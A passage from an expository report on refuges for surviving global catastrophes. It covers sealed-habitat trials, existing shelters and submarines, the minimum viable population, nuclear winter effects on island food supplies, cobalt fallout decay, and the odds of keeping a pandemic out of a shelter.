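Spare parts are probably the hardest supplies to plan because nobody knows in advance which parts will break. A refuge can carry two of every pump and still lose both when the same type of seal wears out in each. Turchin and Green suggest storing many spare parts, along with 3D printers that can print in metal, though the printers would also need spares.

Medicines also expire in storage, and a group of 150 people could not make most of them. Choosing healthy residents helps at first, but not with injuries, difficult births or old age.

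#### Conflict

Missile submarines change crews about every three months, and Turchin and Green know of no case of mass psychosis aboard one. Navies screen their sailors, feed them well and give them exercise machines. But those sailors expect to go home. After a catastrophe, most of their relatives would be dead and nobody would relieve them, so their good record on patrol is weak evidence of how they would behave in a refuge.

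#### Remote communities

People on a remote island have air, water and a way to get rid of heat, so how long they can last depends on what they import. In *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Turchin and Green look for islands with fertile land, fresh water, a local source of energy, a harbour, and hills high enough to escape a tsunami. They expect only a few of the world's roughly one million islands to qualify.

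An island that grows its own food may still depend on imported diesel and antibiotics. Turchin and Green make the same point about Arctic peoples, who know how to survive extreme cold but could lose those skills as they come to rely on rifles and motor boats. The people of North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean, by contrast, reject contact with outsiders. They survived the 2004 tsunami apparently unharmed, and might carry on unchanged if everyone else disappeared.

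### Independence from the surface

Baum and colleagues call their ideal of complete isolation "surface independence". A refuge could achieve it underground, underwater or in space. Isolation protects the people inside from the catastrophe and from desperate or infected survivors, but the refuge loses sunlight, fresh air and the easiest place to get rid of heat.

Baum and colleagues consider three ways to provide food. A stockpile is simple but could fill much of the refuge. Growing plants would also freshen the air, but could make the refuge more dependent on the surface. Synthesising food chemically takes less energy than growing crops, but the food might be less pleasant to eat.

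To remove waste heat, they suggest running networks of pipes into the surrounding rock, or building the refuge beside flowing groundwater or inside ice. USAERDL concluded that glacier wells could absorb the waste heat of a nuclear reactor, so an ice refuge could get its water and cooling from the same wells.

The standard makes most sense for a refuge designed, like Jebari's, for unforeseen dangers. A refuge built only for pandemics could use outside air for cooling, as long as it filtered the air its occupants breathe.

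### What sealed habitats have shown

In 1991 eight people sealed themselves inside Biosphere 2, a complex of greenhouses near Tucson, Arizona, for two years. They grew most of their food, but microbes in the rich soil used oxygen faster than the plants could replace it. Oxygen fell from about 21% of the air to around 14%, and the managers had to pump more in.

Tereza's *EA Architect updates on civilizational shelters and career* (2022) draws lessons for shelters from a documentary about Biosphere 2. Most of the useful farm animals died, while cockroaches spread everywhere. Linch, an adviser to the shelter group that Tereza worked with, was surprised that oxygen was a tighter limit than food and that the crew's quarrels did less damage than expected. The crew stayed to the end, which is mildly encouraging. By the endurance rule, though, Biosphere 2 failed as a sealed refuge on the day it needed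 outside oxygen.

Space agencies have worked on smaller systems. The Soviet BIOS-3 facility housed several successful human experiments over nearly 30 years, and China now leads the field, according to *Critical investments in bioregenerative life support systems* (Porterfield, Tulodziecki and colleagues, 2025). NASA planned a similar test habitat but cancelled the programme after 2004 and demolished the facility.

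The best recent evidence comes from Chinese trials at Lunar Palace, a sealed habitat in Beijing. In one trial, three people lived there for 105 days with 69 square metres of crops. *Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space* reports that carbon dioxide swung between 500 and 5,000 parts per million before settling below 1,000 after 60 days. The plants could keep up with one man and two women but not with three men, so the system would struggle to support even one more survivor.

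Lunar Palace later ran for 370 days, from May 2017 to May 2018. *Microbiomes of air dust collected during the ground-based closed bioregenerative life support* reports that two crews of four took turns living there, in shifts of 60, 200 and 110 days. Porterfield and colleagues describe the trial as supporting a crew of four for a full year, but no individual stayed that long. The trial showed that the habitat could run for a year and that people could live in it for 200 days at a stretch.

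Four other volunteers spent 180 days in a habitat in Shenzhen in 2016, growing 25 kinds of plants. According to *Physiological Acclimatization of the Liver to 180-Day Isolation*, the operators had to ventilate a cabin whenever its oxygen fell below 19% or its carbon dioxide became too scarce for the plants. The crew had multivitamins to supplement their diet, but *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System* reports that, when questioned afterwards, they said they had not taken them.

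These trials tested air, water and crops, but not whether a crew could replace worn-out machinery or treat serious illness on its own. The pumps and lamps came from factories outside, and a volunteer who fell seriously ill could leave for a hospital. The longest trials therefore suggest that a well-equipped group could last about two years with outside help, and rather less without it.

### The refuges that already exist

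A new refuge is worth building only for what it adds to the places where people would survive anyway. Beckstead listed such places, using figures mostly from 1986 to 2014. The table combines that list with some later counts.

| Places | Scale | Endurance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss and Finnish public shelters | About 9 million places in Switzerland (early 2020s) and 4.8 million in Finland (2023) | 4.5 months of food in Swiss communal bunkers (2011) | Empty until an alarm |
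| Government bunkers | At least nine countries | Mostly secret | Known sites are targets |
| Private shelters | Places for about 10,000 people from one American builder (2010) | Six months to five years, according to the builder | Usually empty |
| Nuclear submarines | 130 to 150, perhaps 35 to 70 of them at sea (mid-2010s) | About three months | Few women; dependence on docks |
| Largely uncontacted peoples | More than 100 groups (2014); at least 196 (2025) | No fixed limit | Little resistance to outside diseases |

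Switzerland and Finland have shelter space for most or all of their people, but 4.5 months of food would not feed anyone through several years without harvests unless more arrived from elsewhere.

Officials also might not have time to reach government bunkers after a missile warning. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well these bunkers would work. The US government hid a bunker for Congress beneath a West Virginia hotel until a journalist exposed it in the early 1990s, and Beckstead thinks there may be others the public does not know about.

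Vivos, an American company, planned shelter places for 6,000 people with a year of food, and a store of frozen sperm and eggs to help with rebuilding. The places would only help customers who reached them in time.

Submarines and uncontacted peoples matter more than the other refuges because they need no warning. Some submarines are always at sea, with more than 100 people in each American crew, and uncontacted peoples already live as they would have to after a catastrophe. Survival International, an advocacy organisation, counted 196 uncontacted groups in 2025. The rise from an earlier figure of "over 100" probably reflects better information rather than new groups. The organisation warned that loggers, miners and others threaten many of them. Keeping outsiders away would preserve these existing refuges at far lower cost than building new ones, though there are stronger reasons to do it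 than these peoples' value to everyone else.

### How many people it takes to start again

Estimates of the smallest group that could restart humanity run from about 70 people to more than 1,000. Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions.

The low figure comes from the genetic estimates for Polynesia and the Americas that Hanson drew on. Turchin and Green think one submarine crew could be enough because of the same estimates. But the estimates show only that 70 people can be enough. Groups of 70 that died out left no descendants for geneticists to study, so the estimates are little help in judging how likely a group of that size is to survive.

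The higher figures come from conservation biology. Under its "50/500 rule", a population needs 50 breeding individuals to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term and 500 to keep enough genetic variety to adapt in the long term. The rule does not count children or people past childbearing age, so a real community would have to be larger. In the 2014 paper that Turchin and Green cite for the rule, the biologists Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook argued for doubling both numbers.

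A small group might survive inbreeding. Turchin and Green cite evidence that children of first cousins have 1.3 to 1.6 times the usual 3% rate of birth defects, and that repeated marriages between relatives in Pakistan doubled infant mortality. These harms are serious, but neither would end a population by itself. Bad luck may be the greater danger, since one storm or epidemic could push a community of 70 below the number it needs to survive.

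#### Why the sex ratio matters

Geneticists measure inbreeding with the effective population size, Nₑ. For M breeding men and F breeding women,

Nₑ = 4 × M × F ÷ (M + F)

and inbreeding rises by about 1 ÷ (2Nₑ) per generation. An Nₑ of 50 gives 1% per generation, which is where the short-term half of the rule comes from. A crew of 155 with equal numbers of men and women has an Nₑ of about 155. With 150 men and 5 women it is only 19, and inbreeding rises by 2.6% per generation. Unequal family sizes would make both cases worse.

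A group of 5 men and 150 women also has an Nₑ of 19, but it could have many more children in its first years, and frozen sperm could supply the missing genetic variety. A shortage of women is much harder to fix, because frozen embryos still need women to carry them and medical staff to implant them. Submarine crews of the mid-2010s would therefore have been poor founders for a new population. The US Navy opened submarines to women in 2010, but in 2016 it had selected only 50 for the whole Ohio fleet, and most of them would have been ashore at any given time.

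#### Skills

A submarine crew can run a reactor but may not include anyone who has harvested a crop. Hanson proposed filling a refuge with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers. Beckstead replies that if even a small fraction of people survived outside, they would include far more farmers and hunters than any refuge could hold. In that case, the refuge's skills would matter only if its occupants could teach others or had stores that kept them alive when the farmers outside starved.

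Turchin and Green propose adapting existing submarines by making half of each crew women, training the crews to survive ashore, and adding seeds, textbooks and several tons of tools. They think this could turn 20 to 60 submarines into refuges for between $1 million and $100 million. But they put the chance that submarine refuges would save humanity at 1% to 10%, depending on the catastrophe.

### Who would build one

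In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley call refuges a "pure longtermist good", meaning something that does little for people now alive but improves humanity's long-term prospects. They argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes simply to protect their own citizens, but that argument does not extend to refuges, which would save few of them.

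They estimate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster over the next decade. A refuge for 150 people that never failed would therefore save 1.5 lives on average in that time. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million, so the refuge would be worth about $15 million. Jebari estimated that such a refuge would cost at least $2 billion.

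Shulman and Thornley think a democracy could still fund a refuge if its cost-benefit analysis included what citizens would pay for the sake of their moral commitments. The US Justice Department has already counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans cared enough about future generations to give about $6 each, just once, they could fund a $2 billion refuge. Shulman and Thornley want advocates to persuade people to care that much, but oppose imposing such spending on voters who don't. They count large, permanently isolated colonies among the projects that would cost the present generation too much.

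#### The attempts since 2022

Private donors looked like a quicker route in early 2022. Two biosecurity researchers, Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Ethan Alley, had recommended shelters against biological weapons, and the FTX Future Fund, a new charity backed by a cryptocurrency fortune, listed such shelters among its interests. That April, a post on the EA Forum called for people to help create refuges, and several more posts on the subject followed.

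*Bioweapons shelter project launch* announced in June 2022 that a team hosted by a Swedish charity was recruiting to build a refuge. The project's leader planned to collect 100 ideas before choosing any, because a refuge could cost hundreds of millions of dollars and nobody could test it under real conditions. In the team's preliminary ranking, the highest scores went to options that use places that already exist: isolated island communities (7.8) and protection for uncontacted peoples (7.6). An underground bunker scored 5.3, and a large sailboat came last with −15.1.

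The project's leader soon dropped the plan in favour of work that another group had begun, and by May 2023 described the original announcement as "quite outdated". In August 2022, people interested in shelters had spent a weekend in Oxford discussing them. In *Biodefense Shelters*, Vaniver calls the weekend a "successful failure" because the participants examined shelters, judged them low in value and mostly stopped spending on them. FTX, the most obvious funder, went bankrupt that November.

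Later plans were smaller. *Last Line of Defense* (Horn, 2024) describes an inflatable plastic shelter that keeps out mirror bacteria with a series of filters and higher air pressure inside than outside. Horn, who had recently started a company, expected the first model to hold up to four people and sell for $39,000, a price that covers the protective shell. In the discussion below the piece, Horn conceded that food and water were "not completely solved yet". A critic doubted that a few thousand shelters could keep a viable population alive for more than a few months, because gaskets would wear out and batteries would fail with no industry to replace them. Horn answered that leaks would blow outwards and that occupants could do repairs, but this addresses small holes better than it addresses years without replacement parts.

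Beckstead guessed that prevention and emergency food production would do more than refuges, and he would also increase the general supply of skills, equipment and food that survivors anywhere could use. His guess therefore still looks right compared with building expensive new bunkers, but it is less convincing compared with making cheap changes to existing refuges. Putting seeds and a balanced crew on a submarine that will be at sea anyway costs so little that it would be worthwhile even if it had only a small chance of helping.

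## Catastrophes that darken the sky or poison the land

People on a remote island can turn ships away, but they share their air and sunlight with everyone else. In a sunlight-reducing catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, a giant eruption or an asteroid impact, enough soot or dust enters the air to ruin harvests for years, even on the far side of the world. Distance still helps, because the cooling would be much worse in some places than in others.

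### From burning cities to failed harvests

A nuclear winter would start with fires. If enough buildings, vehicles and fuel burn close together, the fires may merge into a firestorm, whose rising air can carry smoke up many kilometres. In the lower atmosphere, rain would wash most of the smoke out within days or weeks. *Public health and nuclear winter* explains that the stratosphere, the layer above, has no rain and mixes little with the air below, so smoke can stay there for years while it spreads around the globe. Soot also absorbs sunlight and heats the air around it, which helps keep the smoke aloft.

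According to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, a nuclear war would immediately reduce the sunlight reaching the ground and would change rainfall within 10 to 14 days. Land would cool quickly and the oceans more slowly, and some of the cooling might persist for decades after the smoke had gone.

The usual worst case is a war between the United States and Russia that puts 150 teragrams (Tg), or 150 million tonnes, of soot into the upper atmosphere. *Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) ran this case in a modern climate model and compared the result with an older model. In both, the Earth's surface cooled by more than 8°C on average. For comparison, Coupe told Eos, an earth science magazine, that the world had warmed by about 1°C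 since preindustrial times. Sunlight at the surface fell by about 75% within the first couple of years and rainfall by about 58%. In many parts of the middle latitudes, the growing season shrank by 90%.

Boyd and Wilson, who study how New Zealand and other islands would cope with global catastrophes, list crop model predictions for four large countries. The 5 Tg and 27 Tg cases represent wars between India and Pakistan.

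| Country | Calories lost at 5 Tg | At 27 Tg | At 150 Tg |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 13% | 59% | 97% |
| France | 4% | 30% | 98% |
| Russia | 14% | 73% | nearly 100% |
| United States | 11% | 59% | 99% |

*The Largest Crop Production Shocks* (Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues, 2026) examines harvests from 1961 to 2023 and finds that a typical country lost about 30% of its crops in its worst year, usually because of drought. But the world as a whole rarely lost more than 5%, so a country with a failed harvest could buy food from others. After a large nuclear war, almost no country might have food to sell.

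Harvests would be worst around the third year, and the climate would take about a decade to recover. Estimates of how long the soot would dim the sun range from about 4 to 15 years. Some regions would recover more slowly. Even in the 27 Tg case, parts of the northern middle and high latitudes would be unfit for farming for several years, while India and Pakistan would lose less than a tenth of their crops to the cooling. A refuge in Canada would need about ten years of food or a way to grow it indoors, while one in the tropics might need only enough to get through a few poor harvests.

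Smoke and nitrogen oxides would also thin the ozone layer and let in more ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of extra skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia. Most of these deaths would come after ultraviolet levels had returned to normal, because exposure raises a person's risk for life. Clothing and shade would prevent most of the harm, so the extra ultraviolet light should not stop people from leaving a refuge.

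### How much soot would rise

Most researchers agree that the world would cool substantially if a lot of soot reached the stratosphere, but they disagree about whether it would get there. According to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to predict a severe winter, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons tend to doubt it. Ross thinks institutional interests help explain this split, since a severe winter would make a nuclear first strike self-defeating. That may be true, but it doesn't help estimate how much soot would rise.

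The main technical argument is about a simulation of a war between India and Pakistan, run at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner, 2018) reported the results and concluded that widespread cooling was unlikely. A group led by Alan Robock, a climate scientist who has worked on nuclear winter since the 1980s, objected that the simulation had too little fuel, too much wind and too short a run. The simulation also left out the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses into clouds, which would push smoke higher.

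In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos team presented new runs with a range of fuel loads and said that its wind speed of 2.4 metres per second was low enough for a firestorm. The team conceded that the question about clouds needed more work. Critics still point out that the model does not produce firestorms even with a lot of fuel, although several cities had them in the Second World War.

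The disagreement is therefore largely about whether modern cities would burn in firestorms. Modellers at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found that soot from a hundred firestorms would reach the stratosphere and cool the Earth, but only for about four years. The National Academies say the question remains open because modern cities contain different materials from the cities that burned in the 1940s, a blast can put fires out as well as start them, and nobody knows how well rubble burns.

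The size of the war matters too. The 150 Tg case assumes that 4,400 warheads explode, while the largest scenario the National Academies recommend for future studies has 2,000. Boyd and Wilson cite one estimate of 30 Tg for a war between the United States and Russia, with a 90% range of 14 to 66 Tg. On that estimate, the 27 Tg column is closer to what planners should expect, and the 150 Tg column is a stress test. A United Nations panel is due to report on the effects of nuclear war in 2027.

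### Eruptions and impacts

A giant eruption cools the Earth mainly through sulphur, which forms droplets that scatter sunlight. The droplets absorb much less sunlight than soot does, so they warm the surrounding air less and rise less as a result. According to Jehn and colleagues, the volume of rock thrown out matters less to the climate than the amount of sulphur, the latitude and season, and whether other eruptions happen around the same time. Volume matters more for people nearby, since ash from the largest eruptions could cover a continent.

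Boyd and Wilson estimate that eruptions large enough to cause serious concern occur about every 680 to 2,100 years, which is roughly a 5% to 14% chance per century. Few of these would come close to threatening extinction. After Tambora erupted in Indonesia in 1815, Europe avoided famine only by importing grain from Russia. The much larger Toba eruption, about 74,000 years ago, does not seem to have severely harmed India or sub-Saharan Africa. Beckstead adds that our ancestors survived all of the many eruptions of this kind in the past tens of millions of years. People today have better technology, but a far smaller share of them can hunt or farm.

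A large asteroid or comet would throw up dust, soot and possibly sulphur, with similar effects on harvests. Such impacts are much rarer than large eruptions and, unlike eruptions, could happen anywhere, so nobody can say in advance which region is safe. The object would most likely hit an ocean, since oceans cover most of the planet, and might send a tsunami across it. Researchers disagree about how large such waves would be. A low island that is a good refuge from nuclear winter could be a bad one here, so it would be better to have two refuges on different oceans, or one on high ground.

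### Which islands could feed themselves

Jehn and colleagues give several reasons why the Southern Hemisphere would do better in most of these catastrophes. The hemisphere where the event happens usually loses more sunlight, and the Southern Hemisphere has no nuclear-armed countries and fewer large volcanoes. Its larger ocean area also holds heat and slows the cooling of nearby land. Being near the equator helps too. A farm where summers average 26°C could lose eight degrees and still grow potatoes, but a farm in Canada might have frost in July. Frost would also reach deeper into the ground and could damage most drinking water systems north of 25° latitude.

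Boyd and Wilson tested these advantages in a 2022 study of 38 island nations. They reduced each country's 2013 food production per person by the losses in the crop models, then checked whether at least 2,200 kilocalories per person per day remained, which is about enough for people to keep their weight. Eight countries passed in the mildest case, and five of them also passed in the worst.

| Country | Kilocalories per person per day in 2013 | At 27 Tg | At 150 Tg | Extra people it could feed at 150 Tg |
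|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 12,938 | 11,463 | 9,483 | 85 million |
| New Zealand | 9,569 | 7,837 | 4,000 | 4.2 million |
| Iceland | 11,660 | 6,868 | 3,486 | 214,000 |
| Vanuatu | 3,280 | 3,153 | 3,146 | 132,000 |
| Solomon Islands | 3,385 | 2,935 | 2,939 | 231,000 |
| Mauritius | 2,352 | 2,322 | 1,948 | None (short for 145,000) |
| Indonesia | 4,670 | 4,227 | 1,854 | None (short for 44 million) |
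| Philippines | 2,454 | 2,241 | 979 | None (short for 61 million) |

The version in the journal *Risk Analysis* revised some of these figures slightly. Australia's result depends heavily on wheat, which in the models grows about as well there in a cooler climate as it does now. New Zealand does well because it exports so much food. In the worst case, its exported milk powder alone could supply about 90% of its people's calories, even though the country's total production falls by 58% in the models.

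The study also compared the islands on 13 measures, including energy, manufacturing, education and political stability. Australia came first and New Zealand second, with Iceland close behind. Australia has the largest food surplus and produces more than three times the energy it uses. But it is an American ally and hosts intelligence stations, so it could be a target. It might also face large numbers of refugees or an invasion. New Zealand is more remote, so it is harder to attack but also harder to supply.

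#### Fuel and spare parts

Even a country with enough food on its farms may be unable to get it to people in towns. New Zealand moves nearly all its food by road, imports all its refined fuel, and has closed its only oil refinery. When Boyd and Wilson did their study, only 1.2% of the country's vehicles were electric. It also imports valves, tyre rubber, lubricating oil, fertiliser and electronics, and often flies in foreign specialists to repair important machines. Australia's energy surplus would solve only part of this problem, because much of it is coal and gas, while most tractors run on diesel.

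Toby Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that it was hard to see why New Zealand would not come through a nuclear winter with most of its technology and institutions intact. Boyd and Wilson describe how it could fail to do so. As fuel ran down and irreplaceable parts wore out, each failure would make the next more likely, and the country might end up farming much as people did in the 18th century.

That would still be a success for human survival. Societies in the 18th century survived without diesel, although many New Zealanders could die before the country relearned to live that way. Imported fuel and parts matter much more for recovery. If Australia and New Zealand are meant to help restart industry elsewhere, the risk that their own industry might not last is a serious problem. A reserve of farm fuel, or a plant that can turn crops into diesel, is therefore more valuable there than another warehouse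 of food.

Some researchers are studying how to cope without trade. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* looks for crops that could feed New Zealand through a nuclear winter without any trade, even with Australia. *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*, published in 2025, considers growing food in and around the New Zealand city of Palmerston North, which would shorten the distance food has to travel. Its estimates allow for nuclear winters that cut yields by 8% or 61%.

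### Trade and emergency foods

The uneven cooling that makes some islands good refuges would also damage world trade, because several of the biggest food exporters are in the regions that would cool most. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) modelled the effects of 37 Tg of soot from a large nuclear war between India and Pakistan. In the model, a country that loses 30% of its harvest exports 30% less to each customer. Most countries lost between half and all of their imports of staple crops. The study also modelled a worldwide loss of electricity and industry that cut wheat yields by a similar amount but spread the losses more evenly. In that scenario, most countries lost only a quarter to a half of their imports.

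The true loss could be larger, because the model leaves out export bans and hoarding, or smaller, because it doesn't let countries find new suppliers. Either way, islands with surplus food would become much more important to their neighbours, who might come uninvited.

People could still produce food without normal harvests. They could move cold-tolerant crops towards the equator, grow seaweed, or feed natural gas to microbes and process the microbes into protein. Some paper mills and breweries could switch to making food. Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024), in *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, found that with such foods and continued trade, the world could potentially feed everyone, even at 150 Tg of soot. This is an estimate of what is possible rather than a forecast, since governments would have to build new food industries quickly and keep exporting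 food while their own citizens feared starvation.

*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers an even harder case, in which the United States loses all outdoor farming and all trade but keeps its infrastructure. Large food reserves would give the country time to build up other food sources, and its broad industrial base might keep most industry running without imports. A giant eruption abroad might leave the country in a similar position, but a nuclear war probably would not, because it would destroy many of the factories and power stations that the plan depends on.

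### Would a hidden food store save anyone?

A rough calculation supports Beckstead's doubt that a refuge would be the only place with food in a global famine. Suppose the world has nine months of food in store for eight billion people, and harvests stop completely for ten years. If everyone shares it equally, it runs out after nine months. But the same food could keep 600 million people alive for the whole ten years, if it didn't spoil and they could hold on to it. A refuge that feeds 150 people for ten years would add about one four-millionth to that number. For everyone outside to starve, the rest of the world would have to share its food almost perfectly, or waste or destroy nearly all of it.

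Harvests would not stop completely. Even with 150 Tg of soot, five island nations could in theory feed themselves, and Jehn and colleagues also rate Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Uruguay as fairly well placed. ÓhÉigeartaigh judges nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly.

The best argument for an isolated store is that it would be protected from desperate survivors, a benefit Baum and colleagues value. An invasion or a civil war might take an island's large surplus but leave a small, secret store untouched. Isolation would matter even more if a pandemic followed the famine, or if the cooling were worse than anything in the models.

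These arguments justify a few hidden stores if they are cheap, but food that thousands of people can reach would do more to keep a society working under a darkened sky. A working society is better placed to rebuild than 150 people in a mine. Jehn and colleagues mention a proposal to keep stockpiles in the equatorial Andes, near cities such as La Paz in Bolivia. The mountains there are too high for any tsunami to reach and would lose less sunlight than most places. Unlike a secret bunker, a store there would also be near many people who know how to farm at high altitude.

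### Land that stays poisonous

Radioactive fallout from ordinary nuclear weapons fades quickly. A civil defence rule of thumb is that the radiation falls tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion, so after two weeks it is about a thousandth of its level at one hour. Some contamination lasts much longer, but a shelter with a few weeks of supplies can protect its occupants while the radiation is most dangerous.

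A cobalt bomb would be a way to make fallout last. The physicist Leo Szilard described the idea publicly in 1950 and argued that it could cause human extinction. The bomb would have a casing of ordinary cobalt-59. Neutrons from the explosion would turn some of the casing into radioactive cobalt-60, which the winds would then spread. Cobalt-60 has a half-life of 5.26 years, so the fraction left after t years is

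(1/2)^(t ÷ 5.26)

Ten half-lives leave 1/1,024 of the original amount, so a thousandfold fall takes about 53 years. Suppose the contaminated ground gave people outdoors a dose of 100 sieverts a year at first, enough to kill them within a few weeks. After 53 years the dose would be about 0.1 sieverts a year, which is twice the American limit for radiation workers and unhealthy, but survivable.

Food might not be the main obstacle to such a long stay, since 150 people on the minimum rice ration would eat only about 1,700 tonnes in 53 years. But Beckstead notes that existing shelters generally hold no more than about a year of food, and no group has kept pumps, filters and lights running for half a century without new parts. Most of the people who came out would be children and grandchildren of those who went in, and they would have to farm land they had never seen.

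It is doubtful that a cobalt bomb could cover the Earth in fallout. According to the public sources that Beckstead cites, nobody has built one. Britain once tested a bomb with an experimental radioactive tracer, but the experiment failed and the British did not repeat it. According to a 1950 analysis, the casing might not absorb neutrons as intended, and the cobalt was unlikely to spread evenly enough to kill everyone. Anders Sandberg reached a similar conclusion in later unpublished work.

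If the fallout were uneven, survivors could leave their refuge about 17 years sooner in places with a tenth of the contamination, and people in the cleanest places might not need a refuge at all. A refuge that could last half a century would be decisive only if someone managed to contaminate the whole planet heavily enough to kill everyone outside it.

### Extreme warming

Warming would last far longer than the radiation from cobalt-60, since much of the carbon dioxide people release stays in the air for centuries, and no stocked bunker could outlast it. But warming is also slow compared with a nuclear winter, so people would have time to move to cooler regions where crops still grew. Those regions would need room for large populations.

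The places that do best under a darkened sky are not always the safest under extreme warming. Being near the equator helps in a nuclear winter, but Jehn and colleagues list the tropics, the Gulf region and sub-Saharan Africa among the areas most exposed to extreme heat. Small, low islands would also lose land to the sea. New Zealand and Tasmania look better under both hazards because they have mild climates, high ground and plenty of farmland. If warming ever made it impossible to live outdoors anywhere, a refuge could last only if it cooled its own air, grew its own food and made its own spare parts for centuries, and no existing refuge comes close to doing that.

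### Exploding stars

A nearby supernova, or a more distant gamma-ray burst pointed at Earth, could harm life mainly by destroying ozone. The radiation would break up nitrogen in the upper air and form nitrogen oxides, which would also thin the ozone layer after a nuclear war. The worst of the damage from a gamma-ray burst would probably pass within years or decades, because the burst is brief and ozone forms again once the nitrogen oxides have gone. So Beckstead's view that the damage would last too long for a refuge to help seems too pessimistic in this case. Ordinary glass blocks most of the harmful ultraviolet, so a community with greenhouses and some stored food might survive even if crops outside failed.

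A close supernova would be harder to outlast because its cosmic rays could keep arriving for centuries or longer. Rock or deep water would shield people from them, but the refuge would again have to replace everything it used. Events violent enough to sterilise a planet happen at most about once in a billion years, so building a refuge for this purpose alone would make little sense.

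## Pandemics and other threats that spread by contact

A germ that lives only in people can reach a refuge only if somebody carries it there, so a group that meets nobody from outside avoids the disease even if it kills everyone else. The group doesn't need thick walls, and it may not have to wait long, because such a germ dies out once it runs out of people to infect.

Contagion is the clearest case for isolation. Beckstead found only two sudden catastrophes in which the people in a refuge might plausibly be the sole survivors: a pandemic designed to kill everyone and a cobalt bomb. But isolation fails if one infected person gets in, if animals carry the disease, or if the germ can live without a host.

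### Getting inside before the disease does

Suppose a shelter stands empty until an alarm, and by then a share f of the population carries the disease without knowing it. If n people enter, each equally likely to be a carrier, the chance that none of them is one is

(1 − f)^n

| Share of people unknowingly infected (f) | 10 people enter | 100 people enter | 1,000 people enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
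| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically zero |

The chance that no carrier enters the refuge depends almost entirely on the expected number of carriers, n × f, where n is the number of people entering and f is the probability that each is a carrier. When the expected number is one, that chance is about 37%, whether 100 people enter with a 1% probability each or 1,000 enter with a 0.1% probability each.

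A short delay can therefore make a shelter fail. If infections double every three days, f rises tenfold in ten days. If the alarm comes ten days late, the chance that none of 100 people is infected falls from 90% to 37%. After another ten days, it is almost zero.

Real groups don't quite fit the formula. Families tend to catch a disease together, which improves the odds by concentrating carriers in fewer households. If 100 people arrive as 25 families of four, and 1% of families are wholly infected while the rest are healthy, the chance of a clean start is 78% rather than 37%. But people who can afford a place in a shelter probably travel more than average, and they might catch the disease on the way.

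Dividing the shelter helps more than either of these effects hurts. Suppose the same 100 people enter ten sealed compartments, ten to each, with f at 1%. Each compartment has a 90% chance of being clean, and the chance that at least seven are clean is about 99%. The survivors could join up once the disease had died out in the other compartments. A shared ventilation system or kitchen would undo this advantage.

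### What quarantine on entry can fix

Quarantine lowers the share of people entering a refuge who are infected. If it catches nine in ten carriers, a group of 100 drawn from a population with 1% infected has a 90% chance of bringing no infection into the refuge, compared with 37% without quarantine.

Quarantine before entering a refuge works well only if people wait separately. If 100 people spend three weeks in one hall, a carrier can infect someone on the last day, and that person will enter the refuge looking healthy. The wait also has to exceed the longest incubation period, not the average one, and early in a new pandemic nobody knows how long that is. A few diseases, such as typhoid, can leave people infectious for years without symptoms, and even a long quarantine won't identify these carriers without a reliable test.

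The managers of a shelter that fills during an emergency also have to turn people away, possibly including sick children, because admitting one infected person could kill everyone inside.

### Refuges that people already occupy

Jebari's permanently occupied refuge avoids most of these difficulties, because its residents went in before the disease existed. A false alarm also causes them little disruption, since they only have to keep the door shut for a few weeks.

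Jebari's yearly change of residents could let a disease into a refuge. If a disease spreads unnoticed for two months, there is a one in six chance that the change falls within those months, and a quarantine of several weeks might not catch every carrier. With twelve refuges, it would clearly be better for human survival to stagger the changes, one each month. Only two refuges would then have admitted anyone during those two months. If all twelve changed residents on the same day, there would be a one in six chance that all of them were at risk together. Staggering the changes should cost little more.

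A refuge needs rules for its door. Jebari wants residents to be able to seal it from the inside against infected or desperate people. Residents might also rush out to look for relatives, so Jebari suggests requiring a majority vote to open the door, or a temporary lock triggered by a sharp fall in world share prices. Share prices seem a poor trigger, because the American market was still reaching record highs in mid-February 2020, weeks after COVID-19 had reached several continents. A lock triggered by unusual hospital admissions, or by any credible report of a new disease, would close sooner.

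### Islands in 1918 and in COVID-19

The influenza pandemic of 1918 was close to a natural experiment in Samoa. In November a steamer from Auckland brought the disease to Western Samoa, where the New Zealand administration let passengers ashore. About 8,500 people died, more than a fifth of the population. In American Samoa, the US Navy governor quarantined arriving ships and kept away boats from Western Samoa. Nobody there is known to have died of influenza. The two populations had much the same climate and way of life, so border policy probably explains most of the difference in deaths. Wilson (2017) notes that border closure also worked at times on other islands and on military bases during that pandemic.

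COVID-19 tested many more islands. *Pandemic Refuges* (Baum and Adams, 2022) collects death rates up to 18 January 2022 for ten island nations that rank highly as possible refuges. The estimated figures come from the University of Washington and are meant to correct for deaths that officials missed.

| Country | Official deaths per 100,000 people | Estimated deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
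| New Zealand | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 11 | 11 |
| Iceland | 12 | 18 |
| Japan | 15 | 56 |
| Sri Lanka | 71 | 84 |
| Cuba | 74 | 110 |
| Malta | 98 | 119 |
| Jamaica | 85 | 155 |
| The Bahamas | 183 | 273 |
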